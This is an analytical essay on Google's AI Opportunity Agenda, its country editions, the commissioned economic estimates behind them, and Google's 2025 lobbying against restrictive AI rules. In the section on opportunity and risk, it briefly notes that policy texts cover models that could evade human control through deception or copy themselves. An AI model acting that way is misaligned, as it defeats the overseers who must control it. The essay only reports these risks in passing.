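# Google's AI Opportunity Agenda and Its Economic Case in AI Policy

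## What Google proposed in 2023 and the argument behind it

Google's *The AI Opportunity Agenda*, a 22-page policy paper released on 14 November 2023, urges governments to invest in AI infrastructure, train workers to use AI, and spread its use through public services and ordinary businesses. Throughout, it argues that policy should count the benefits a society fails to obtain from AI as a loss, alongside the harm AI may do. Google kept this opportunity framing in later editions for individual countries and regions, which included economic estimates, and used it to argue against particular laws. In 2023 Google also called the attention that governments were giving to risk "strong and appropriate", but it had dropped that judgement by 2025.

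Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced the paper after a few weeks of government activity on AI safety. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on 30 October, and the G7 governments had just issued a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced systems. On 1 and 2 November Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on the dangers of the most capable models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Google and its research arm, Google DeepMind, among the companies that took part. In *An opportunity agenda for AI*, Walker (2023) wrote that it was time to "widen the aperture on this work". Google praises the order and the code in its paper but does not mention the summit.

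### From one pillar of three

The Agenda grew out of a white paper that Google had published six months earlier, on 19 May. *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence* has three pillars. "Opportunity" covers research funding, enabling laws and jobs. "Responsibility" covers the regulation of risky uses, and "security" covers malicious users, export controls and the safety of advanced models. Google wrote that a sound agenda had to advance all three, "not any one at the expense of the others". The November paper expands the opportunity pillar.

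An early version of the later argument appeared in May, when some people were calling for a halt to AI development. In *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, Walker (2023) answered that a halt was unlikely to work and would "risk missing out on AI's substantial benefits".

The November paper omits several proposals that Google made in May. In the earlier paper, Google wanted the law to place duties on suppliers of high-risk systems, which it defined as those meant for uses that could significantly harm people or property or threaten access to essential services. Suppliers would have to document known risks, submit to assessment by independent experts (from inside or outside the company) and disclose the results, and would face penalties if they did not comply. Google also wanted public money for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend,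 and it suggested that governments consider thresholds of size or capability above which a model would need extra oversight. Google describes the Agenda as building on the three pillars, so it did not withdraw these proposals by leaving them out, but a minister who read only the November paper would find far fewer requirements to place on Google.

### Infrastructure and law

The first of the Agenda's three parts covers what is needed to build AI. Its most ambitious request is a Global Resource for AI Research, a shared pool of data, software and the computing power needed to train and run AI models, for use by academics, start-ups and smaller firms. Walker compared it to the planned National AI Research Resource in the United States, but on a larger scale. It would also help poorer countries train their own researchers. Google cited as a model an institute in Sofia, Bulgaria, that it had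 helped launch by investing in cloud infrastructure. Google did not estimate the cost of the global resource or propose who should run it.

Google asks for a copyright exception that lets developers train models on protected works without a licence. It calls a copyright framework with such exceptions "one strong predictor" of which countries will lead in AI, but cites nothing to support the prediction. Google's May white paper had paired fair use with "choice and control" for publishers and creators over the reproduction of their works. The November agenda drops that phrase and asks instead that policymaking represent users, scientists and "the creators using these tools", a different group from the creators whose work goes into the training data. Google takes a similar position on privacy, supporting safeguards, notice and user controls while asking that the law preserve the ability to process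 publicly available data.

The Agenda also endorses risk-based regulation, meaning rules that are stricter for more dangerous uses of AI. A system that helps diagnose cancer would face heavier duties than one that recommends songs. Google adds that responsibility should fall on whichever party (developer, deployer or user) has the most control over preventing the harm. Risk-based regulation is widely accepted, but the Agenda's version would focus on applications. This matters for frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, because they have no single use. Some of the dangers that worried governments at Bletchley come from what such a model can do, before anyone has chosen an application for it.

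Google also asked for trade agreements that let data cross borders freely, and it called for "renewed focus" on digital rules at the World Trade Organization and in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a set of US-led talks with Asian countries. Three weeks earlier, US Trade Representative Katherine Tai had withdrawn American proposals for free data flows and for a ban on rules forcing companies to store data locally, so that Congress would have room to regulate large technology firms (Lawder, 2023, *US drops digital trade demands at WTO*). Senator Elizabeth Warren praised Tai for resisting Big Tech lobbyists, while Senator Ron Wyden, also a Democrat, called the decision "a win for China, plain and simple".

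Congress had already approved the principles Google was asking for as part of the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement, by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. Meredith Broadbent recalled these votes in CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, a critique of Tai's decision. But the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, welcomed the American reversal in its *SC Statement on USTR JSI E-Commerce Decision* (2023), published the day after the Agenda. It warned that provisions still in the draft trade text would hurt developing countries' domestic digital industries. This warning is in tension with Google's stated wish to keep AI from becoming "the domain of only the richest countries".

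### Workers and adoption

In the second part, Google concedes that AI can be "a disruptive force" and that its gains will not reach every worker without help. It proposes a global AI corps to give workers hands-on practice with AI in their jobs, and an adjustment assistance programme for workers displaced by AI, aimed at lower-wage workers and rural or underserved communities. The programme's name echoes trade adjustment assistance, the American scheme for workers who lose jobs to imports, which Google says has not prepared people well enough for new occupations. Google also wants governments to open flexible immigration routes for AI experts and commit to training new researchers quickly, for example within 18 months. It warns of "skill atrophy" when AI takes over the routine tasks that beginners used to learn from, and advises against telling everyone to learn to code, since AI may soon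 handle basic programming.

The third part is about adoption, the use of existing AI tools rather than the invention of new ones. Walker wrote in his announcement that adoption matters because technology competitions are often won "by the best to deploy". Google recommends that governments carry out national AI opportunity assessments, reviewing health, education, transport and other services to find where AI would help most. It also recommends transparent procurement rules and "cloud-first" standards, under which public bodies prefer rented computing to their own machines. For small firms, it suggests digital coaches, grants and low-interest loans. In May, Google had placed government adoption under the security pillar, next to military logistics and finding ships lost at sea. By November, it was presenting government adoption as a way to improve public services and a means of "building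 trust" in the technology.

This part closes by calling on regulators to ask which rules would help firms adopt AI, as well as how to keep risk in proportion. It says they should hold AI and non-AI systems to the same expectations, because "even imperfect AI systems can improve on existing processes".

### What Google stood to gain or lose

Many of these requests would also bring Google money. It sells cloud computing, so cloud-first procurement would enlarge its market, and a publicly funded research pool that rents capacity from commercial providers might do the same. Loans for small firms that adopt AI would partly pay for the kind of products Google sells. A training exception would spare it licence fees, free data flows suit a company that serves the whole world from shared infrastructure, and easier visas would widen its pool of recruits. The flood forecasting tools for India and Bangladesh,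 which Google offers as a first candidate for public investment, are also its own.

Adoption also has a political benefit. In January 2025, Walker openly argued that getting governments to use AI tools "makes for better AI policy and opens up new opportunities" (Claims Journal, *Google Pushes Global Agenda to Educate Workers, Lawmakers on AI*, 2025).

The costs to Google are small by comparison. It promises to update its career certificates, build an industry coalition on jobs and support research on work, but it does not say how much it will spend on any of these. Risk-based rules would require some compliance work, and Google would sometimes be liable as the developer. A shared research resource might help a future competitor. Taxpayers would pay for the expensive items, especially adjustment assistance, and Google does not suggest that AI companies should contribute. The requests that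 would have cost it most were the May paper's assessments, disclosures and penalties. The remaining requests could still be good policy, but this imbalance is a reason to examine the argument for them closely.

### The argument, premise by premise

Google never sets out its case as a formal argument, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Google argues that the benefits of AI are large but will not arrive automatically, and that policy has so far focused mainly on harm. It concludes that governments should promote adoption and count the benefits lost when a rule restricts AI.

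Google relies on examples to show the size of the benefits. The best is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicted the structures of 200 million proteins and became a working tool across biology. Others are much weaker. Students who used an AI literacy tool once a week improved their writing by 71%, but Google mentions no comparison group. A college raised its graduation rate from 54% to 86% after it used an AI model to identify students at risk of dropping out and gave them extra support, but the support may account for most of the gain. The finding that 91% of small businesses using AI had success with it comes from a survey by Constant Contact, a marketing-software firm, and leaves out businesses that saw no use for the technology. The paper doesn't estimate the benefits for a whole economy, though later editions do. If the benefits turn out to be modest or slow, little is lost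 by waiting, and the case for subsidies and lighter rules is weaker. Retraining displaced workers would still make sense, because they would need it even if AI's benefits were small.

Google gives two reasons why the benefits are not automatic, and they support different policies. The first is inertia, because owners of small firms are busy and traditional industries prefer to wait and see. That supports coaches and loans, but if firms buy AI as soon as it is profitable, the loans mostly subsidise purchases that would have happened anyway. The second is distrust. Google writes, "Unless people trust the technology, it will not be adopted at scale". If distrust is the obstacle, then testing, disclosure and liability are also adoption policy, and the duties that Google left behind in May belong in an opportunity agenda.

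The claim about policy's attention is the easiest to check, and it holds only in part. Biden's executive order, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains early versions of several things that Google requested two weeks later. Biden told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists, to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource within 90 days and to aim at training 500 new researchers by 2025. He told the Small Business Administration to support new AI institutes for small firms and to review whether its loan programmes covered AI adoption, and he asked the Labor Department for options to help displaced workers. Google itself cites the order on the small-business institutes. (Biden's successor, Donald Trump, had revoked the order by the end of January 2025, as the Federal Register (2025) shows.)

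The international texts fit Google's description better. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", yet both items on its agenda for further work concern safety. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, only one of the eleven actions, the ninth, is mainly about developing AI for beneficial ends.

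Google's premise that governments have neglected AI's benefits is largely wrong for the United States. Where it is wrong, Google is asking governments for more of what they had already begun. Even where it is right, governments may have good reason to focus on harms, because companies earn money from AI's benefits and will pursue them unprompted, while much of the harm falls on other people. Google's best answer is that private firms also won't fully supply basic research, compute for universities and retraining, because they earn too little from them.

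The core of the conclusion is sound. A rule is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it blocks plus the cost of compliance, and a regulator who ignores the blocked benefits will approve too many rules. Google's point about imperfect systems is an example. Suppose doctors miss ten tumours in a hundred and an AI system misses seven. A regulator who bans the system for its seven errors leaves patients with ten. It is right to compare the system with doctors, but the comparison needs care because one faulty system can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. The regulator also needs to count all the harms and consider which losses are permanent, since society cannot undo a catastrophe but can often gain a delayed benefit later, except for the patients who die in the meantime.

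### Opportunity and risk

The Agenda presents addressing AI's risks and pursuing its opportunities as compatible. Throughout, Google writes of "not only" the harms "but" the potential, and it calls AI "too important not to regulate". In an interview for Fox Business' *Google releases 'AI Opportunity Agenda' for policymakers*, Walker said that "responsibility and opportunity are two sides of the same coin". Two weeks later, the emphasis had shifted towards the risk of missed benefits. In *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*, a speech at the European Business Summit that stressed competitiveness, Walker (2023) repeated the line about the coin but also said that "the biggest risk may be missing out on AI's potential", and quoted a Google-commissioned estimate of the gains to the EU economy.

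The coin metaphor works fairly well for trust, since safer products may sell better, but poorly for many actual decisions. Google had admitted this in May, when it wrote that rules aimed at the highest-risk applications can deter innovation in the most valuable ones.

The Agenda lists mostly familiar risks: errors, false information, bias, inequality, lost privacy and disrupted work. It leaves out the use of AI to make weapons or mount cyberattacks, and the possibility that people lose control of an advanced system. Yet the documents Google praises in the same pages cover these risks. The G7 governments listed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. Biden's order covers models that could evade human control through deception. At Bletchley, governments spoke of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

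Google was aware of these dangers. On 27 October, 18 days before the Agenda, Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described future systems that might conduct cyber operations, help develop weapons or take harmful actions that nobody intended, and reported work on tests for such abilities. The reporter Gerrit De Vynck noted that James Manyika, a senior Google executive, had signed a statement that year comparing AI's "risk of extinction" to pandemics and nuclear war. Google covered the benefits in one document and the gravest dangers in another. Policy papers are ordinarily organised this way, but it suits this argument badly because the Agenda asks governments to weigh benefits against harms while presenting only the milder harms.

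### Reception

Published criticism of the Agenda from the time is scarce. Fox Business quoted only Walker. McKay approved of the Agenda's breadth and its attention to AI literacy in *Google Shares Plan How Governments Can Make AI Broadly Beneficial*, an article for the AI news site Maginative.

The May white paper had drawn more debate. Roger Montti, in Search Engine Journal's *Google Policy Agenda Reveals AI Regulation Wishlist*, objected that the bodies Google wanted to set standards were full of technology-industry insiders, and that Google mentioned open-source AI only once, in connection with liability for misuse. He also read the paper as a plea for less regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the mandatory risk assessments and penalties it proposed. That criticism would have fitted the November text better. McKay, in *Google's Policy Agenda for Responsible AI Deserves Consideration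 and Critique*, found the May proposals reasonable but asked who would benefit from the research and training money, and insisted on oversight bodies that enforce rules, "not self-regulation".

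## Country editions from 2024 and the economic estimates behind them

From 2024 Google adapted the Agenda for individual countries and regions. Several of these editions put a large economic figure near the front, which the original had not done. The figures for Britain and the European Union come from studies that Google paid for. They are estimates of what AI could add if it spread widely and people made good use of the time it saved, but Google usually repeated them without those conditions. The EU figure amounts to less than one percentage point of extra growth a year, which would still matter in an economy that has grown by about 1.3% a year since 2010.

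### The same three parts for each government

Australia's edition appeared on 27 May 2024 with the original's three parts: infrastructure, workforce and adoption. *Unlocking Australia's AI Opportunity* (Longcroft, 2024) supported it with an estimate by the national science agency, CSIRO, of A$315 billion by 2030. That sum covers all digital innovation, not only AI.

The American edition, Google's *An AI Opportunity Agenda for the United States*, is two pages long. In it, Google changed the global AI corps of 2023 to an American AI Corps and proposed workforce clinics where community-college students would get hands-on practice with AI. Google also asked Congress to pass the CREATE Act, a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent, and called for an "AI Opportunity Alliance" with friendly countries. The British edition also proposed the alliance, suggesting the United States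 as a first partner.

Google's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* (2024) proposed a National Research Cloud, which would give researchers and government data scientists computing power, AI tools and a secure place to keep large public datasets. It also proposed a National Skills Service, which would assess workers' skills, direct them to courses and let short courses add up to recognised qualifications. Weinstein (2024), in *How AI can bring new opportunity in the UK*, singled out these two proposals as "truly transformative". Google also asked the government to extend an energy-cost scheme for heavy industry to cloud computing. At the time, it was investing $1 billion in a data centre in Hertfordshire.

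The EU edition followed in October 2024 with twelve recommendations. Google (2024) asked for an "AI-first" approach to public procurement, which went further than the cloud-first standards of 2023. It also asked for "proportionate" application of the AI Act, the EU's new law on AI. The edition kept adjustment assistance for displaced workers, as an addition to the Pact for Skills, an existing EU training partnership.

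Google adapted its copyright requests to existing law in each place. It told Britain to catch up with the EU by allowing text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of work, for commercial purposes, while telling the EU that its existing exceptions were "fit-for-purpose". It also warned Britain that binding rules on frontier models could drive away investment and talent. The new Labour government had promised such rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, as ITPro's *Google says UK needs policy step change to embrace its AI potential* noted.

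Google launched an AI Sprinters framework for emerging economies in 2024 and turned it into a checklist the next year. The checklist, *10 policy gold standards for AI leadership* (Huang and Shmooely, 2025), puts cloud capacity and cloud-first policies at the top. Its tenth standard is that governments should see how existing laws apply to AI before writing new ones. One of its model cases, a system that processes environmental violation reports in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, runs on Google Cloud. It recommends a national skills plan but, unlike the EU edition, no assistance for people who lose their jobs.

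Google changed its three-pillar template in its AI Pioneers report, which covers countries that already invest heavily in AI. *How governments are driving AI adoption for economic growth*, an article about the report on the OECD's AI policy site, lists the new pillars as infrastructure, skills and a "supportive policy framework". Adoption, previously the third pillar, became the aim of all three. Regulation got its own pillar, with a warning that governments must guard against "missed uses" of AI as well as misuse.

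### Why Google expects large gains

Six senior people at Google and Alphabet, including Manyika, Walker and the economist Hal Varian, set out the economic reasoning in January 2024 in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that AI has the makings of a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity. Such a technology is useful almost everywhere, keeps improving and leads to further inventions.

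Their case for growth starts from demography. An economy grows when more people work or when each hour of work produces more. Rich countries are ageing, so more of their growth will have to come from productivity, which has been weak. In the United States, productivity grew by 1.7% a year in the decade before the financial crisis and 0.5% a year in the decade before the pandemic. In large service sectors, which account for nearly 80% of American jobs, it grew by 0.16%. AI seems well suited to that kind of work. In the studies they cite, call centres using AI resolved 14% more issues an hour, and programmers using it finished set tasks 55% faster.

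Ben-Ishai and colleagues rely on forecasts by others to extend their case from call centres to whole economies. Goldman Sachs expected generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, and McKinsey expected 0.5 to 0.9. Ben-Ishai and colleagues stress that the gains depend on firms reorganising, workers retraining and small businesses taking part. AI could also widen inequality and displace workers, and fear of either could slow its spread.

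This is a better argument for the three-part agenda than anything in the 2023 paper, because it explains why buying the technology is not enough. It is also hard to reconcile with Google's own headline figures. On this account, useful technology takes "decades" of further innovation and policy choices, but the British figure is for 2030.

### Where the headline figures come from

The £400 billion figure comes from Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), which Google commissioned. Public First, a British policy consultancy, started with an American database of 17,000 work tasks across about 800 occupations. It had a large language model judge how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half. It then weighted the tasks by importance, added them up using American employment and wage data, and matched the results to British occupations.

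The consultants assumed that the full economic effect would take 10 to 20 years to appear. Counting from 2023, that is 2033 at the earliest, so a figure for 2030 should describe a partial gain. Ebrahimi (2023) reported in The National that the estimate also leaves out effects on some jobs and businesses. Google's 2024 British edition repeats the £400 billion and credits Public First, but doesn't mention either point next to the figure.

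In the EU edition, Google credits the €1.2 trillion and the 70 hours saved per worker to a 2023 report by Implement Consulting Group, a Danish consultancy. Both figures actually come from Public First's *Google's Economic Impact in the EU 2023* (2023), which Google also commissioned. Google had credited them correctly at the time. In *Now is the AI opportunity for Europe*, Brittin (2023) named Public First and described 70 hours as "about two weeks of work".

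Public First based its €1.2 trillion estimate on Goldman Sachs's list of tasks that generative AI could automate. It calculated those tasks' share of each occupation and weighted it by wages, assuming no gain on other tasks and no change in capital per worker. The result is the "total possible improvement" in productivity, expressed as extra value added. The calculation does not account for how many firms will adopt AI or what they will pay for it. Public First gave no date for the total, only for the 70-hour estimate, which is for 2030.

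A year later Google commissioned a study that did deal with adoption, Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024). It also follows Goldman Sachs, and puts the gain at €1.2–1.4 trillion, or 8% of GDP, in ten years. It assumes that adoption reaches 50% by the mid-2030s and is complete after 20 to 25 years. It expects generative AI to assist 61% of jobs and to take over much of the work in another 7%. Assisted workers account for €1.0–1.1 trillion of the gain. People moving from the most exposed jobs into other work account for €300–350 billion, minus up to €100 billion because some would be less productive in their new jobs.

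Implement Consulting Group acknowledges that its estimate of an 8% gain is fragile. The gain falls to 5% if displaced workers do not find productive new work, and to 2% if adoption comes five years late. The consultants add in a note that the gain may partly overlap with growth that forecasters already expect from new technology. *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive* (Brittin, 2024), which announced the study, summarized the estimate as 8% in ten years.

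The same 8% figure appears in other reports. The Irish Times' *Generative AI could boost Irish GDP by €45bn, Google-commissioned report claims* (2024) cites an estimate, also from Implement Consulting Group, that generative AI could raise Ireland's GDP by 8% within ten years. *The European AI innovation opportunity* (2025), which Implement produced in partnership with Google, starts from the 8% and adds an estimated €450 billion from faster innovation. These estimates use the same method, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

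The policy advice circulates in a similar way. Implement's 2024 study recommends that the EU "promote widespread adoption and universal accessibility", the exact wording of a heading in Google's country editions, and refers readers to Google's Opportunity Agenda for details. A month later, Google published an EU edition that cited Implement for the benefits.

### From trillions to yearly growth

€1.2 trillion is 8% of an economy of €15 trillion. Public First gives no date for this gain, but Implement allows ten years for one of the same size. An economy that ends a decade 8% larger than it would otherwise have been has grown about 0.8 percentage points faster each year (1.0077^10 ≈ 1.08).

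The 70 hours are about 4.4% of a working year of 1,600 hours, which is close to the European average. If people used every saved hour as productively as their other hours, they would do 1,600 hours' worth of work in 1,530 hours, and output would rise by 4.6%. Spread over the seven years from 2023 to 2030, that is about 0.6% a year. Saved time alone therefore doesn't produce the 8%, although Google quotes that figure with the 70 hours as if both measured the same gain.

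£400 billion was about 15% of Britain's GDP in 2023. Adding that much by 2030 would take about 2% of extra growth a year, somewhat less than Public First's figure of 2.6%.

| Estimate | Total gain | Period | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, £400 billion | about 15% of GDP | 7 years | 2.0% |
| EU, more powerful AI | 10% of GDP | 10 years | 1.0% |
| EU, €1.2 trillion | 8% of GDP | 10 years | 0.8% |
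| EU, 70 hours, all used productively | 4.6% of output | 7 years | 0.6% |
| EU, displaced workers not re-employed well | 5% of GDP | 10 years | 0.5% |
| EU, adoption five years late | 2% of GDP | 10 years | 0.2% |

The conversion guards against the common mistake of reading a higher level of GDP as annual growth. Jackson (2024), writing for TechRepublic, described the European result as "8% of growth a year", which would more than double the economy in a decade. Implement had invited the error by calling the 8% an "annual contribution", but it meant that GDP in that later year would be 8% higher than without generative AI.

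The table also shows how much the estimates depend on method. The same consultancy produced both estimates within a few months of each other, yet it put the British gain, relative to GDP, at nearly twice the EU's. The two economies do not differ enough to explain that gap. The consultancy used a language model's ratings of individual tasks for Britain and Goldman Sachs's more restrictive list for the EU.

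The late-adoption scenario matters most for Google's argument about missed benefits. In it, the gain falls from 8% to 2%, but Implement measures that fall at a fixed date, when adoption would otherwise have been spreading fastest. An economy that starts five years late could reach the same 8% about five years later, though it would lose the extra output of the years in between. A regulator weighing a rule that delays AI should count that lost output, but should not treat the whole gap as permanent.

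### Lower estimates, and why faster tasks may not mean more output

Much of the disagreement among economists is about how widely firms will use AI and how much they will save. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology*, which models British growth from 2026 to 2036, shows how such assumptions affect the estimates. For each sector, the consultancy multiplies the productivity gain of a worker who uses AI by the share of tasks AI can help with, and then by the rise in the share of firms using it. In a hypothetical sector where the productivity gain is 30%, AI can help with 40% of tasks, and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, the sector gains 4.8%. If the share of firms rises by only 10 points, the gain is 1.2%.

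Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took about 20% of American work tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Average cost savings of about 14% on those tasks would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by 0.66% over the decade. Allowing for some extra investment, he expected GDP to be about 1% higher, or 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. This growth rate is roughly an eighth of the one implied by Google's European figure.

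Acemoglu's estimate is now out of date. He relied on experiments with 2023 chatbots, and AI agents can now complete long pieces of work, so his inputs are probably too low. The commissioned estimates also assumed 2023's tools, so better AI would raise them too. His method has held up better than his result, because a task that AI can do still adds nothing to output until a firm finds it worthwhile to use AI for it.

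Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD (2025) later estimated larger gains. They found that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in countries such as the United States and Britain, and less in several other G7 economies. Google's European figure of 0.8% a year is plausible by that standard, though somewhat optimistic for much of the continent. The British figure of 2% a year is well above the range.

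Large gains on programming tasks can lead to much smaller gains in finished software. In a study reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. This could happen because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. If it is just over a third of the work, and planning, testing and review take as long as before, a team that codes 2.8 times as fast can make only about 30% more releases. Users also may not want that many more programs.

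The finding covers only one industry, software, and firms may reorganise around the bottlenecks, as Ben-Ishai and colleagues expect. But it casts doubt on a weak assumption in the commissioned studies, that saved time becomes output somebody wants to buy. The studies rely on this assumption because they add up time saved on tasks and value it through wages.

### Who paid and who would gain

SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies, objects to the practice of commissioning such research. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* argues that large technology companies fund consultancies and think-tanks because the results will mostly support them, and that the volume of such work drowns out other evidence. Most of its examples concern two earlier EU laws on online platforms, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. For instance, Copenhagen Economics estimated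 for Google in 2021 that limits on personalised advertising could cost the EU €76–106 billion a year.

The organisations they criticise reject the charge. ITIF, an American think-tank with funding from several technology companies, told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without that money and that it has also criticised the technology industry. It accused SOMO of attacking ITIF instead of addressing its analysis. Oxera, a consultancy that wrote studies for Amazon, said its conclusions were its own and described its work as "evidence-based analysis that informs policy debates".

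ITIF is right that a funder's interest does not make a number wrong. Google's consultants did not invent their method, and their 8% for Europe is close to the 7% that Goldman Sachs had published for the world. They also published enough of their assumptions for others to check them. But SOMO's point about selection still holds, because a client can choose to repeat an honest consultant's high estimate for years without its conditions. Public First states that Google does not endorse any estimate in its reports, yet Google's executives cite the largest ones in the forewords.

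In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of productivity hides the question of who receives the gains, and that firms and their shareholders may benefit while workers do not. The 8% GDP figure doesn't show who would benefit, because it would be the same whether the gains went to wages or to profits.

In the commissioned studies, Public First found that 79% of European businesses planning to invest in AI-based automation were likely to move workers' freed-up time to more valuable tasks. Implement Consulting Group found that the share of businesses expecting to cut pay because of AI fell from 44% in 2023 to 19% in 2024. Both figures reflect employers' plans and expectations. But Implement also estimates that 8% of women work in jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 5% of men. Some of the money would also leave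 Europe. In a survey Implement cites, 58% of the European start-ups that depended on advanced foreign AI bought it from North America, where Google is one of the sellers.

### The British edition and the government's plan

Britain is the country where Google's agenda most appears to have shaped policy. In January 2025, four months after the British edition, the government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Ministers said they would take forward all 50 of its recommendations. The plan's title and much of its content resemble those of Google's agenda.

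Clifford recommended expanding public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030, while Google had wanted a research cloud. Both wanted more public data opened to AI developers and faster power connections for data centres. Clifford also recommended making Britain's rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the EU's, which is very close to Google's request.

The dates and sources weaken the case that Google influenced the plan. The government had already commissioned it in July 2024, when Google welcomed its launch that September in the British edition. Google also cited earlier official work in support of several of its requests. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had already recommended allowing text and data mining, and an independent review had called for more public computing power. Clifford could have taken these ideas directly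 from that work.

The proposals most clearly Google's own were a research cloud and a National Skills Service, which it had been promoting since Public First's report of July 2023. The plan contains neither under those names. Clifford instead proposed a unit, which Google had not requested, to build up Britain's own AI companies. When the government announced the plan, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate of gains worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade, rather than the £400 billion figure.

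Google may still have influenced the plan through meetings or consultation responses. The two documents show that the company and the government wanted many of the same things at the same time, but not that either persuaded the other.

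## Google's case against restrictive AI rules in 2025

In March 2025, Google wrote in its 12-page *Response* (2025) to the Trump administration's request for information on AI policy that "for too long, AI policymaking has paid disproportionate attention to the risks". Sixteen months earlier, in the Agenda, it had called the focus on risk "strong and appropriate". The period Google criticized in 2025 presumably includes the autumn of 2023, so it had changed its judgment of that period, and it cited no evidence for the change. Google also asked the government to test advanced models for abilities that could help people make weapons or mount cyberattacks, two dangers it had left out of the Agenda.

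Google also described the harm from regulation differently. In 2023 it wrote mainly about benefits people would miss, such as better health care and public services. In 2025 it named "innovation, national competitiveness, and scientific leadership". This is a stronger argument against delay, because a country that loses a technological lead may never recover it.

### The political setting

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in January 2025, and in February the White House asked companies and the public for ideas. The same month, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", rather than AI safety (*Remarks*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws on US tech companies". Google quoted another line from the speech, about catching "lightning in a bottle", on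 the first page of its submission to the White House. Google had campaigned on "opportunity" since 2023, but the word is too common to suggest that Vance took it from the company.

Any company writing to this administration had a reason to play down risk. OpenAI filed its own proposals on the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025). Even Anthropic, known for its concern with safety, framed the dangers in terms of national security, as the technology newsletter Platformer noted in *America crafts an AI action plan*. Google may therefore have chosen the word "disproportionate" partly to suit its audience. But its emphasis had begun to shift long before Trump's election. In November 2023, Walker told European businesses that the biggest risk might be missing out.

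### What Google asked for

Google called a possible shortage of new energy "the core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term. It cited a projection that AI data centres' power demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. It asked for faster permits, more transmission lines and government help in "de-risking" investment in new kinds of power generation. Such help could leave the public with part of the loss if a project failed.

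Google objected to the "AI diffusion" export rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days to control where advanced chips could go. Google said the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers, which include Google. It wanted simpler licensing but also more resources for the agency that enforces export controls, including AI tools to catch smugglers.

Google's most consequential legal request was for pre-emption, a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Google argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow development and that national security is a federal matter. The first argument has some force, because a developer trains one model for the whole country, so a single strict state can in effect set the rule for everyone. But Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so pre-emption without a federal framework would have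 removed developers' duties under state law without replacing them. Google asked for a "unified national framework" but didn't say what it should require of developers, and it proposed a federal regulator only in June 2026.

Google wanted copyright exceptions for training AI on publicly available works. It said these would not significantly affect rights holders and would spare developers "unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations". These claims are in tension, because the negotiations would be about payments that rights holders would otherwise receive. More than 400 Hollywood figures told the administration that AI companies could negotiate licences, as other industries do. Google also wanted privacy law to exempt publicly available information, and wanted to keep a procedure that lets companies ask the patent office to cancel patents granted in error.

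Google opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy a product or show attackers how to bypass a model's protections. It preferred model cards and technical reports, in which developers describe a model and its tests, and called them "already an industry norm". The worry about attackers is reasonable for details of safeguards, but not for much else that a regulator might want to know, such as whether a company tested a model before release. A regulator could also receive sensitive details in confidence.

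Google wanted the US government to oppose rules abroad that restrict AI development, especially those that "would primarily affect U.S. companies". It held that governments should generally not place "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models.

One of the Agenda's three parts was about workers. The submission covered them in the last item under the heading "pro-innovation federal framework", together with the recruitment of foreign experts. Google still supported retraining but no longer proposed a dedicated adjustment programme for people who lose their jobs.

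### Testing for weapons and cyberattacks

Google asked the government to build up its own ability to evaluate frontier models in areas where the government has "unique expertise", naming cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Officials know things about weapons that they often cannot share with companies, so a company working alone may not be able to tell how dangerous a model's answer is.

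Google suggested that the Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, create voluntary evaluations for major risks and write guidelines for "responsible scaling", the practice of adding safeguards as models become more capable. They would also develop safety benchmarks and protections against tampering, and help private evaluators get established. Google linked this work to progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in most kinds of intellectual work. It also asked the United States to agree with allied countries on risk thresholds for frontier models.

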